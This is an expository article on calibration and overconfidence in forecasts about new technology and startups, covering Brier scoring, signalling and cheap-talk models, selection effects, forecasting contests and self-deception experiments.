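# Calibrated and Overconfident Forecasts in Technology Investment Claims

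## What calibration and overconfidence mean, and how they are measured

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record warrants, and it affects pessimistic predictions as well as optimistic ones. Psychologists and meteorologists developed most of the measures. Calibration matters for new technology because companies raise money for products years before anyone can see whether they work, and founders, investors and critics tend to say flatly that something "will" or "will never" happen. Checking whether their confidence is justified mostly means counting how often they are right, but their claims need some work before anyone can count them.

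### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Founders often make claims like "Our product will be on sale within two years," which sound definite but can be hard to judge even after the deadline. If the company has by then taken deposits but delivered nothing, or has sold forty units to one friendly pilot customer, the founder and a disappointed investor could each argue in good faith that they were right.

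To prevent that argument, somebody has to specify the exact event, a calendar date and a probability at the start. A version that can be scored is "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2028 at least 1,000 customers outside the company will have paid for the device and received it."

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described the clairvoyance test, the usual check on a question's wording. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what it meant. At the same meeting, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people kept asking him for the year in which computers would reach human-level intelligence and got angry when he refused to name one. He thought the question was ill-formed, and Tetlock agreed that it fails the test.

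The date matters because forecasters who miss often say that only their timing was wrong. Tetlock describes an expert who in 1992 predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997, centred on Crimea. Much of what he described happened in 2014. Tetlock admits that this complicates the scoring, but the five-year forecast still failed. For an investor, timing is often the most important part of the claim, since the company may run out of money before the forecast comes true.

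Words can't replace a numerical probability. Tetlock reports that people take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. "Will" is too definite, because taken literally it means 100%, and a speaker who meant that would accept a bet at any odds. A near-certain claim either gives a probability of about 95% or more or says "will" without a number. Anyone scoring a "will" claim without a number has to choose one for the speaker.

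Predictions of failure also need a deadline and a threshold. In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, declared, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share." Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) includes the remark, but Ballmer gave no deadline and no threshold for "significant". The result also depends on the market he meant. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* gives the iPhone's share as 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world market for all mobile phones. The rest of Ballmer's remark helps a little, because he referred to all 1.3 billion phones sold and guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3% of them. On that reading, his estimate was too low by a factor of two or three, a smaller error than the quotation's reputation suggests. He still gave a probability of 0% to an outcome he hadn't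 precisely defined.

This is a common obstacle. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for large collections of scored long-range forecasts, it found only a few, and they taught little, partly because of vague wording. Even professional question writers make mistakes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of questions that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has annulled at about 8%. The paper also describes a system of AI agents that writes such questions. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and threw out three because the data needed to settle them were not available, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection. A careful claim therefore also names the source that will settle it.

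### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration has an exact meaning once a person has made enough scorable claims. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) defined a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of correct answers among those given the same probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the claims a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence come true. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

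A forecaster can have either without the other. Suppose three investors look at the same twenty planned product launches, eight of which later succeed.

| Investor | Probabilities given | What happened | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% to all twenty | 8 of 20 succeeded | Yes | No |
| Ben | 95% to ten, 50% to the other ten | 7 of his favoured ten succeeded, 1 of the rest | No | Yes |
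| Cleo | 70% to Ben's favoured ten, 10% to the rest | 7 of the favoured ten succeeded, 1 of the rest | Yes | Yes |

Ada knows only the base rate, which is how often similar past cases turned out a given way. Her numbers are calibrated but don't help in choosing between companies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts (the meteorologists' term for calibrated ones) are not hard to produce if they don't have to carry any information. Ben can pick out the better ten launches, which is worth money, but he is much too sure of them. Cleo sorts the launches exactly as Ben does and gives them the right numbers.

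Real forecasters have shown the same pattern as Ben. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters gave an 80% or higher chance of rain, it rained half the time. When they gave a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their probabilities were far too high. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination because, as Zhu and Ebert note, a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination.

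### Three forms of overconfidence, and optimism

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three errors that researchers have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Moore and Healy also include exaggerating one's chance of success in this category. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she had the top score but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and it appears as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. Of the empirical studies they found, roughly 64% examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

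People who overestimate their own performance can still rank themselves too low against others. Moore and Healy had 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some close to impossible. Before and after each quiz, participants assigned probabilities to the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 correct answers but thought they had 1.50, and they ranked themselves too low against the other person. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores and ranked themselves too high. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64.

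Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own results and worse information about everyone else's. Both estimates therefore move towards what people expected beforehand (a score of about 5.4 on the trivia quiz), and estimates of other people's results move further. If this carries over to business, founders working on something harder than they expected should overrate their own results without necessarily thinking themselves better than their rivals, but a trivia quiz is weak evidence for that. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, and the theory does not explain it.

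Moore and Healy also identified a problem that affects technology claims. Much of the older research asked people two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they were. With only two possible answers, being too sure that one is right is both overestimation and overprecision, so the two errors can't be separated. "We will launch within two years, 95%" has the same problem because it also has only two possible outcomes. To separate the errors, one has to ask the founder for a probability distribution over launch dates, which may be centered too early, too narrow, or both.

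Optimism is something else again: expecting better results than occur. Collins (2018), in *The three faces of overconfidence*, keeps it apart from all three forms. The difference is one of direction. An optimist's probabilities for good outcomes are too high across the board, while an overconfident person's probabilities are too extreme at both ends, so that a critic who gives a technology a 1% chance can be overconfident without a trace of optimism. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) uses a model with a separate number for each error:

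$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

*p* is the stated probability and *f* is how often the event happens. Perfect calibration is α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. A β below 0 means they are too high everywhere, which is optimism if the event is welcome. At the start of that experiment, 300 novices judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancer, and their α averaged about 0.28 with β close to zero. If β is exactly zero, a person with that α is right about 70% of the time on events they put at 95%, and events they put at 5% happen about 30% of the time. For a pure optimist with α = 1 and β = −1, events put at 95% happen 87% of the time, events at 50% happen 27% of the time, and events at 5% happen 2% of the time.

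### The Brier score

The commonest way to put a single number on all this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a speaker makes ten claims at 95% confidence and six come true. Each success adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for a total of 3.625 and an average of 0.3625. If the speaker had given the same ten claims 60%, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The 95% forecasts score worse than giving every claim 50%, which would average 0.25.

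Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state their true beliefs. Suppose a founder privately believes that her claim has a 60% chance of coming true. If she states a probability *q*, her expected score is 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 0.6. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the rule used the unsquared distance, she would do best to claim 100%. Brier wrote in 1950 that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

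Published Brier scores use two different scales. Brier's original formula adds up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those of the modern version for yes-or-no questions. The Good Judgment Project, the team with which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, used the original scale, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. On that scale, the near-certain speaker above would get 0.725. The Brier score also penalizes extreme errors fairly lightly. Some alternatives, such as the logarithmic score, give an infinite penalty when a claim made with 100% confidence proves false.

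In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the claims by stated probability. Let *n*ₖ be the number of claims at probability *P*ₖ, *f*ₖ the share of those that came true, and *f̄* the share of all *N* claims that came true. Then:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

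For the ten claims at 95%, the calibration error is (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225, discrimination is zero because every claim got the same probability, and the base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 60%, the calibration error is zero and the other terms are the same. The whole gap between the scores of 0.3625 and 0.24 is therefore calibration error, and the 60% speaker knows no more than the other about which claims will succeed.

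Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is also a difference between two scores. In the example of the three imaginary investors, Ada answers 40% to everything and scores 0.24. Ben scores 0.261, and Cleo, who makes the same distinctions as Ben with corrected numbers, scores 0.15. Ben's calibration error is his score minus Cleo's, or 0.111. His discrimination is Ada's score minus Cleo's, or 0.09. The base-rate uncertainty is Ada's score. Despite his ability to pick winners, Ben scores slightly worse than Ada.

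A better calibrated forecaster can still be worse overall. Bosse and colleagues scored several AI models on 1,499 questions, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini had less calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018). It also discriminated less well (0.067 against 0.076), so its Brier score was worse (0.155 against 0.149). For comparison, about 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

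The split also works poorly on small sets of claims. If every claim has a different probability, each group holds a single claim, *f*ₖ is always 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire Brier score as calibration error. Scorers avoid this by grouping nearby probabilities into bands.

### Ranges

Many claims in a pitch concern quantities, such as revenue in year three or months until launch. A forecaster can give a range and a probability for these: "I am 80% sure that we will launch between 18 and 30 months from now." An evaluator can check a forecaster's ranges by collecting many of them and counting how many contained the actual value. Ranges given at 80% should contain it 80% of the time. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow, an error called overprecision. If nearly all do, they are too wide.

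A forecaster can easily game a simple count of how many ranges contain the true value. She could score 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges on eight questions out of ten and absurdly narrow ones on the other two. Her ranges also have to be wide where she knows little and narrow where she knows a lot.

Moore and Healy's participants did better on the second check than on the first. Moore and Healy took the range closest to 90% certainty from each person's probabilities for the possible quiz scores. These ranges averaged 90.5% certainty, covered about three of the eleven possible scores, and held the actual score 73.1% of the time. People with wider ranges tended to be further off, so they had some sense of how little they knew. The ranges held the actual score 55.1% of the time when people gave them before seeing the quiz, and 85.6% when they gave them afterwards but still did not know their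 scores. A founder who projects revenue for a product that does not yet exist seems more like the person who has not seen the quiz.

### How many claims it takes

A perfectly calibrated forecaster is still wrong, on average, about one in twenty of the claims she makes with 95% confidence. Over twenty such claims, she has a 64% chance of at least one failure, which a critic who looks for it will find. Bosse and colleagues describe a single outcome as one draw from a distribution that nobody observes.

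How strongly a single failed claim suggests overconfidence depends on its stated probability and how the critic found it. A failed claim at 60% is almost no evidence of overconfidence. A failed claim at 95% is stronger evidence, because someone whose 95% claims succeed only 60% of the time fails eight times as often as a calibrated forecaster would (40% against 5%). But this comparison holds only if the critic picked the claim before knowing the outcome. Famous bad predictions don't meet that condition, because they became famous by failing, and the same person's successful predictions usually weren't recorded.

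Ten claims, picked in advance, are much stronger evidence. If the speaker's 95% claims came true 95% of the time, four or more failures in ten independent claims would occur in about one in a thousand sets of ten. A small set of claims can therefore reveal gross overconfidence, but smaller errors take many more claims to detect. In a simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a forecaster whose probabilities contained random error averaging 6.5 percentage points still beat a perfect forecaster in about 24% of fifty-question tournaments. *The forecasting proficiency test* and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* both say that judging one person takes around 100 questions.

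Very few founders make a hundred dated, scorable claims, so researchers who study technology predictions usually have to pool claims from many people. A pooled record can show that a group is overconfident without showing which members are. The claims also have to be reasonably independent. If a company promises ten launch dates and misses them all because one funding round fell through, the ten failures provide little more evidence than one would.

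## Theory: why a speaker may claim near-certainty

A count of failed claims can show that a group of founders overstates its chances, but not why. The reason matters because the remedies differ. A founder who says "90%" needs a reason to be honest if he knows his project is a long shot, and better information if he believes the figure. Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, most of which do not assume that anyone is foolish.

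### Cheap talk

Suppose a project costs 1 million and pays 8 million if it succeeds. The founder knows that its chance of success is 10%, but the investor does not. Such projects return 0.8 million on average, so the investor would decline if she knew the odds. She funds the project only if she believes the chance exceeds 12.5%, because 12.5% of 8 million equals the cost. The founder gains from the funding whether or not the project works, so he claims a 90% chance of success.

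If she believes him, she expects 7.2 million back on her 1 million and invests. But she can work out that a founder with a 2% or a 60% chance would say the same thing. If every founder says 90%, she learns nothing from the claim and has to rely on the base rate. She then funds all such projects, including this one, if 15% of them succeed, but none, not even the few good ones, if 8% do.

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who is in the founder's position. She wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, so her employer learns nothing when she says she is able. In another version, a low-ability Sally would find the demanding job too stressful to want it, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. Cheap talk can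 therefore be informative if both sides want the same decision.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case where a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. The speaker ends up reporting a broad range that contains the truth. Suppose an engineer tells her company's board how likely a prototype is to work. Before she speaks, the board thinks any chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. She wants a slightly bigger budget than the board would choose, so she would like the board to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. She can't credibly report an exact number, because the board would subtract 10 points, she would then add 20, and so on.

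Two words can still convey information. Suppose "unlikely" means below 30% and "likely" means above it, so that the board assumes 15% when it hears "unlikely" and 65% when it hears "likely". An engineer whose true figure is 25% wants the board to believe 35%. Since 15% is closer to 35% than 65% is, she truthfully says "unlikely". If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two words would stop conveying information.

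The main weakness of cheap talk as an explanation is that, in the theory, nobody is fooled. The investor knows what the founder wants and allows for it, so on average the founder gains nothing by exaggerating. The theory also does not explain why founders exaggerate in words that sound like certainty. Farrell and Rabin point out that a worker, Sally, could say "swordfish" to mean high ability, as long as the employer knew the code. They remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

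The founder in the example also knows his true odds, which real founders often don't. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) studies a speaker who may know nothing, and finds that listeners are sometimes better off when they can't tell whether the speaker is informed.

### What a penalty for missing changes

Now suppose that a founder who claims 90% and fails pays for it, through a damaged reputation or perhaps in court. Let the funding be worth 1 to him and let a miss cost him 1.25. If his true chance is *p*, making the claim is worth it when

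$$1 - 1.25\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.2.$$

The founder with a 10% chance would expect to lose 0.125, so he keeps quiet. An investor who hears "90%" can therefore conclude that the chance exceeds 20%, which is more than she needs. But the 90% figure is still false. If founders' true chances spread evenly from 0 to 40%, those who claim 90% succeed 30% of the time. The claim separates better projects from worse ones but is badly calibrated, like Ben's forecasts in the earlier three-investor example.

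In general, the cutoff is one minus the ratio of the gain from funding to the loss from a miss. If the loss is no larger than the gain, every founder makes the claim and the investor learns nothing from it. For "90%" to come only from founders who really have a 90% chance, the loss would have to be ten times the gain, and few founders are likely to face that. A heavier penalty also hurts the investor, because founders with chances between 12.5% and 20% are worth funding but now stay silent. A loss of about 1.14 times the gain would put the cutoff at 12.5%.

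Real penalties usually depend on the size of the lie. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a penalty that rises ever faster as the claim moves away from the truth, and finds that almost everyone still exaggerates because listeners expect it. If founders with a true 30% chance usually say 60%, listeners will assume that a founder who honestly says 30% has much worse odds. The founders with the best prospects bunch together at the highest claims because the scale has a maximum, as probability does at 100%, and they run out of room to distinguish themselves. Larger penalties for lying reduce the exaggeration.

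Some investors may believe what they hear. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that speakers then inflate their claims, sophisticated listeners infer the truth, and credulous ones make bad decisions. The model suits quantities without an upper limit, such as revenue projections. It also gives a reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its deal-making. If every investor saw through biased research, the bank would want to separate the two voluntarily, because the bias would just make its research less believable. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds that a partly naive audience leads to inflated language and biased decisions, but also that the speaker gives it more precise information than an entirely suspicious audience would receive.

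Credulous investors and penalties for missed forecasts therefore explain the inflated wording that pure cheap talk does not. The amount of inflation depends on the size of the penalty and how many investors are credulous.

### Selection without bias

A founder can also be too optimistic without lying or being biased. Suppose many people consider starting the same kind of company, which has a 20% chance of success. Their honest estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, so they are right on average. If only people whose estimates exceed 30% start a firm, the average founder says 35%, but 20% of the firms succeed.

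*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) describes the general form of this. People choose the action that they think is most likely to succeed, and that tends to be one whose chances they have overestimated. The same happens to a single founder who compares several ideas. If she has five ideas, each with a true chance of 20%, and her estimates scatter as above, the highest of her five estimates will average about 33%. An article on the business school website INSEAD Knowledge traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on why decisions so often disappoint the people who made them.

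The same selection applies to critics. If only people who put the chance of success below 10% write that the technology will fail, their average estimate is 5%, which is 15 points too low. In a debate between the founders and these critics, the average estimates would be 35% and 5%, and people with estimates near 20% would not take part.

In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia simulated market entry by 100 potential entrepreneurs whose estimates of their own skill were imperfect but unbiased on average. Each entered if their estimate made the market look profitable. They ran the simulation 50,000 times for each setting. In a tough market, where only the top 16% could succeed, 84% of entrants failed when the estimates carried no information about skill, and 8% failed when the correlation between estimate and skill was 0.9. In both cases, everyone who failed had overestimated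 their own skill.

In a follow-up simulation, Hogarth and Karelaia lowered everyone's estimates so that the population was strongly underconfident, with a correlation of 0.5 between estimate and skill. In the tough market, 22% of entrants still failed, and most entrants had still overestimated themselves. So an investor who finds that active founders are too optimistic can't conclude that founders are unusually overconfident people.

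Selection affects how to read a well-known survey that Hogarth and Karelaia cite. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 entrepreneurs about their chances of success. Four in five put them at 70% or better, and a third were certain. Only 39% gave odds that good to other businesses like theirs. The survey did not include people who had thought about starting a business and decided against it. If selection was at work, they would have been the more pessimistic ones.

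The explanation works only if founders don't correct for selection, though. A founder who knew that estimates scatter widely around 20% would lower her own estimate of 35%. Van den Steen rules out this correction by assuming that people start with different beliefs and see no reason to prefer anyone else's. That seems realistic for new technologies, where nobody has a solid base rate. But the founders in the example estimate 35%, and selection can produce claims of 95% only if some honest estimates are already that high.

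Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, comes closer to explaining near-certainty. Someone who combines several pieces of evidence gives most weight to the ones that seem most precise, and these tend to be the ones whose precision she overestimates. She therefore overestimates the precision of her final estimate. The error tends to grow as she gathers more data, so a founder with three years of research could be more overprecise than one with three months. Experience may not help much either, because people with different starting beliefs, Van den Steen (2002) argues in *Skill or Luck?*, will credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which makes it harder to learn from either.

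### Contests and the arms race of confidence

Many people who make confident predictions about technology are not raising money. Analysts and columnists, for example, benefit from being noticed, and audiences tend to remember whoever made a prediction first.

Suppose ten pundits all believe that a battery company has a 60% chance of delivering a working cell this year. A magazine offers a prize for the best Brier score, split equally if there is a tie. If all ten say 60%, each expects a tenth of the prize. A pundit who says 100% instead wins the whole prize if the cell arrives, and so expects 60% of it. The others can see this too, and the forecasts reach an equilibrium when six say 100% and four say 0%. Each of the six then has a 60% chance of a sixth of the prize, and each of the four has a 40% chance of a quarter, so everyone again expects a tenth. Anyone who switched sides or went back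 to 60% would expect less.

Ten pundits who agree about the odds can split into six enthusiasts and four doomsayers, all claiming far more confidence than they have, if each wants the best score in the group. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards honesty only in someone who wants a good score, not in someone who wants to beat the others. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who cares about beating a rival should typically push her probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a well-calibrated person can look overconfident. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that most competitions still give the prize to the highest total score, although researchers know that this doesn't reward honest reports.

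Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare the motive to win a contest, which pushes forecasts away from the consensus, with concern for reputation, which pushes them toward it. If the consensus expects a new electric car to sell 10,000 units and an analyst's own, equally reliable research points to 20,000, her honest forecast is 15,000. In a contest with many competitors where the closest forecast wins, their formula gives a forecast of about 16,200. Moving away from the consensus makes her slightly less likely to be right, but if she is right, she shares the prize with fewer people.

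If she only wants a reputation for good information, and her audience takes forecasts at face value, she says 12,500. Sales will probably be near 15,000, so she wants to look like someone whose research pointed there. An honest forecaster with that research would have averaged 15,000 with the consensus and said 12,500. Audiences eventually catch on, and Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become vaguer without being biased in either direction. Most of the studies they cite on company analysts find exaggeration, as in the contest, though other economists have questioned whether the effect is statistically solid.

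The model assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome and don't care who invests. Neither is true of founders, so the model fits pundits better. Readers who understand the contest could also undo the distortion. In the battery example, they could average the ten forecasts, which still gives 60%.

*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes a competition in which speakers are rewarded before anyone knows who was right. Confident people win over voters, donors, employees, customers and investors, so each rival tries to sound more confident than the others. Eventually everyone sounds as confident as possible, like the founders who all said 90%, and listeners can no longer tell who is competent. Moore and Bazerman write mostly about politicians, and they note that candidates who sound sure of themselves often avoid promises that someone could check. Joe Biden took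 less risk with "build back better" than he would have with a specific growth rate. The same incentives should lead founders to prefer a confident tone to a dated target, although many founders do give dates.

The arms race in confidence lasts only if listeners keep rewarding confidence after it stops being informative. A listener who noticed this would ignore the speaker's tone and ask for the test results. Whether investors do this is an empirical question.

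### Self-deception

A founder might come to believe his own pitch because belief makes him more persuasive. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Someone who believes what he says avoids the nervousness or hesitation that may give away a knowing liar. He also avoids the mental effort of keeping track of both the truth and the story.

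This is a hypothesis about human evolution, and psychologists have tested parts of it in experiments on persuasion. Its assumptions are that listeners can pick up signs of conscious lying and that the benefit of persuading them outweighs the harm of acting on a false belief. It implies that people become more confident when they expect to need to convince someone, and that founders act on what they say. A founder who knows that his chance is 10% might claim 90% and keep his savings in the bank, while a self-deceived founder would put them into the company.

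But a founder may also believe in his company because the belief is pleasant. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and balance that pleasure against the worse decisions that optimism causes. A little optimism does little harm. Suppose each point of exaggeration in a founder's private estimate gives him 20 units of pleasure, and the harm from his mistakes, in the same units, equals the square of the exaggeration. One point then gives 20 units of pleasure and 1 of harm. He does best at ten points, with 200 units of pleasure and 100 of harm, and beyond 20 points he is worse off than if he had been realistic. The model explains optimism even when the founder has no audience, but it explains moderate optimism better than certainty, because the harm grows faster than the pleasure.

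Self-deception is hard to identify because the term implies that a founder has one true belief hidden under the one he reports. Moore and Bazerman doubt that people generally have a single true belief. They cite experiments in which speakers' assertive tone was only weakly related to the confidence they claimed, and others in which people seemed far less sure when asked about every possible answer than when asked about the one they had picked.

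### Predictions that help to bring themselves about

A confident prediction can also change the outcome. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to about every two years. Chip companies later used the trend as a schedule, publishing joint roadmaps of what chips would need by a given year. Equipment makers built machines to fit the schedule because they expected chip makers to buy them, and chip makers planned on having the machines.

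In the 1990s the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip used Moore's law to show how an expectation can become a requirement. Once a company believes its competitors will keep up with the trend, it has to keep up too, and their combined efforts produce the trend they all expected.

Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that a prediction comes true if everyone involved believes its chance is *p*. The prediction fulfils itself when *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose a new chip needs investment from dozens of suppliers. If they put the chance of success below 50%, they stay away and the true chance is 5%. If they put it higher, they invest and the true chance is 95%. A forecast of 5% or 95% is therefore correct if the suppliers believe it, and a persuasive speaker or critic could move the industry from one to the other.

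Most startups probably don't work like this. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of success without funding and a 10% chance with it. A founder who claims 90% and gets the money has doubled its chance of success, but the company will still fail nine times out of ten.

The speaker also has to be able to influence the outcome. A founder can affect whether suppliers invest or engineers join, but he can't change the physics of his device. In the mid-2000s, for example, heat stopped processor clock speeds from rising as they had for decades, even though chip companies had strong incentives to keep raising them. A commentator without an audience among suppliers or customers has no influence on the outcome.

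Believing in success also may not improve a person's own work. Moore and Bazerman describe experiments in which Tenney, Logg and Moore gave people a maths test, then told some they had done very well and others they had done badly. The two groups performed about the same on a second, equivalent test. Follow-up experiments on trivia, athletic performance, endurance and attention found no effect of confidence either. Observers still bet money on the confident group, even when they knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random. Moore and Bazerman allow that confidence could help by making people persist or by impressing others, and the chip roadmaps would have worked by impressing others.

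Moore's law is also an example that people picked after it had succeeded. Industries have missed many schedules they set, and nobody can rerun the history of chips without the prediction to see how much difference it made.

### Investors who live off a few large wins

Investors could stop many false claims by refusing to fund the people who make them. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, have less reason to refuse than one might expect, because they usually earn most of their profit from a few investments.

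Suppose a fund puts 1 million into each of 100 companies. Each company has a 3% chance of paying back 100 million and otherwise pays nothing, and every founder claims a 90% chance of success. On average three succeed, and the fund turns 100 million into 300 million. The founders' average Brier score is about 0.79, far worse than the 0.25 they would get for always saying 50%. Their overconfidence doesn't hurt the fund, because an investment that can pay back 100 times its cost breaks even at a 1% chance of success. The fund would have made the same investments if every founder had truthfully said 3%.

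The fund's two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. Backing a company that fails costs it 1 million, and turning away a company that would have succeeded costs it 99 million. If the fund lost even one of its three winners by refusing to deal with founders who exaggerate, it would give up far more than it saved. Hogarth and Karelaia mention the same kind of reasoning for founders, who may accept poor odds because the prize is large. Some investors may be making a mistake, though. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, investors who enjoy optimism overestimate their returns and come to prefer gambles with a small chance of a huge win.

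None of this makes the claims true, and 97 of the 100 founders in the example were wrong. The fund's return also depends on successes paying as much as it expects. If a success paid 20 million, a 3% chance would return only 0.6 million on average for each million invested, and the founder's false certainty might have hidden this from the fund. An investor who believes the claim about the project from the start of this section, which has a 10% chance of paying 8 million, loses money on average.

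Other people hear the same pitch but can't spread their risk. An engineer who takes part of her pay in shares holds shares in only one company, so in the example there is a 97% chance that they are worthless. A customer who redesigns a product around a promised component is in a similar position. The fund can discount the founder's certainty, but the engineer and the customer may have based their plans on it.

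### What theory cannot settle

Nearly every explanation here could account for a founder who claims a 90% chance of success for a company whose real chance is 20%. He could be lying for money, or he could be the most optimistic of many people who considered the idea. He could also have convinced himself, or be trying to sound surer than competing founders.

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by finding out what he believes in private. For example, they could pay him under a proper scoring rule for an anonymous estimate. If he then says 20%, the 90% was meant for the audience. If he says 35%, selection could account for his private optimism. If he still says 90%, he may have persuaded himself, but optimism he holds because it is pleasant would give the same answer, so researchers would need to know whether he was more modest before he had anyone to convince. None of these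 answers would rule out a self-fulfilling prediction, which depends on what suppliers and customers do next.

Theory also doesn't show how strong each effect is, because the models depend on numbers that outsiders rarely know. These include how much a founder loses when a claim fails, how widely honest estimates vary, and what share of investors believe what they hear. For example, the lowest private estimate at which a speaker would claim 90% rises from zero to 90% as the loss from a miss rises from one to ten times the gain from making the claim.

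Several effects can also add up in one person. If a founder's true chance of success is 20%, selection could raise his honest estimate to 35%, and the wish to be funded could raise his public claim to 90%. Selection would then account for 15 points of the 70-point gap, and salesmanship for the other 55. Someone who sees only the pitch and the success rate of similar companies can measure the gap but can't tell how much each effect contributed.

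## Experiments on how speakers become overconfident

Once an experimenter has paid a speaker for an honest private estimate, the gap between the speaker's claim and the record splits into two parts:

$$s - f = \underbrace{(s - b)}_{\text{strategic}} + \underbrace{(b - f)}_{\text{sincere}}$$

*s* is the stated probability, *b* is the speaker's private belief, and *f* is how often such claims come true. Even a perfect lie detector would find only the strategic part of overconfidence, which is the difference between *s* and *b*.

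### Coming to believe one's own pitch

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the theory that people deceive themselves to better persuade others. They gave 288 people in Munich a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they would soon meet "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing the employers that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two.

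A €3 prize gave participants a reason to answer honestly. Each person named the chance of winning at which a lottery ticket would be as good as a bet on their own score. The computer then drew a ticket at random. If its chance of winning was higher than the one they had named, they got the ticket, and otherwise they got the bet. Someone who named too high a chance would sometimes get the bet when the ticket was better.

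People who didn't know about the interviews put their chance of being in the top two of their group at 57.8% on average, and those who expected to persuade someone put it at 62.0%. Calibrated answers would average 50%, since half of each group is in the top two. So people who didn't know about the interviews were about 8 points too optimistic, and expecting to persuade someone added about 4 more.

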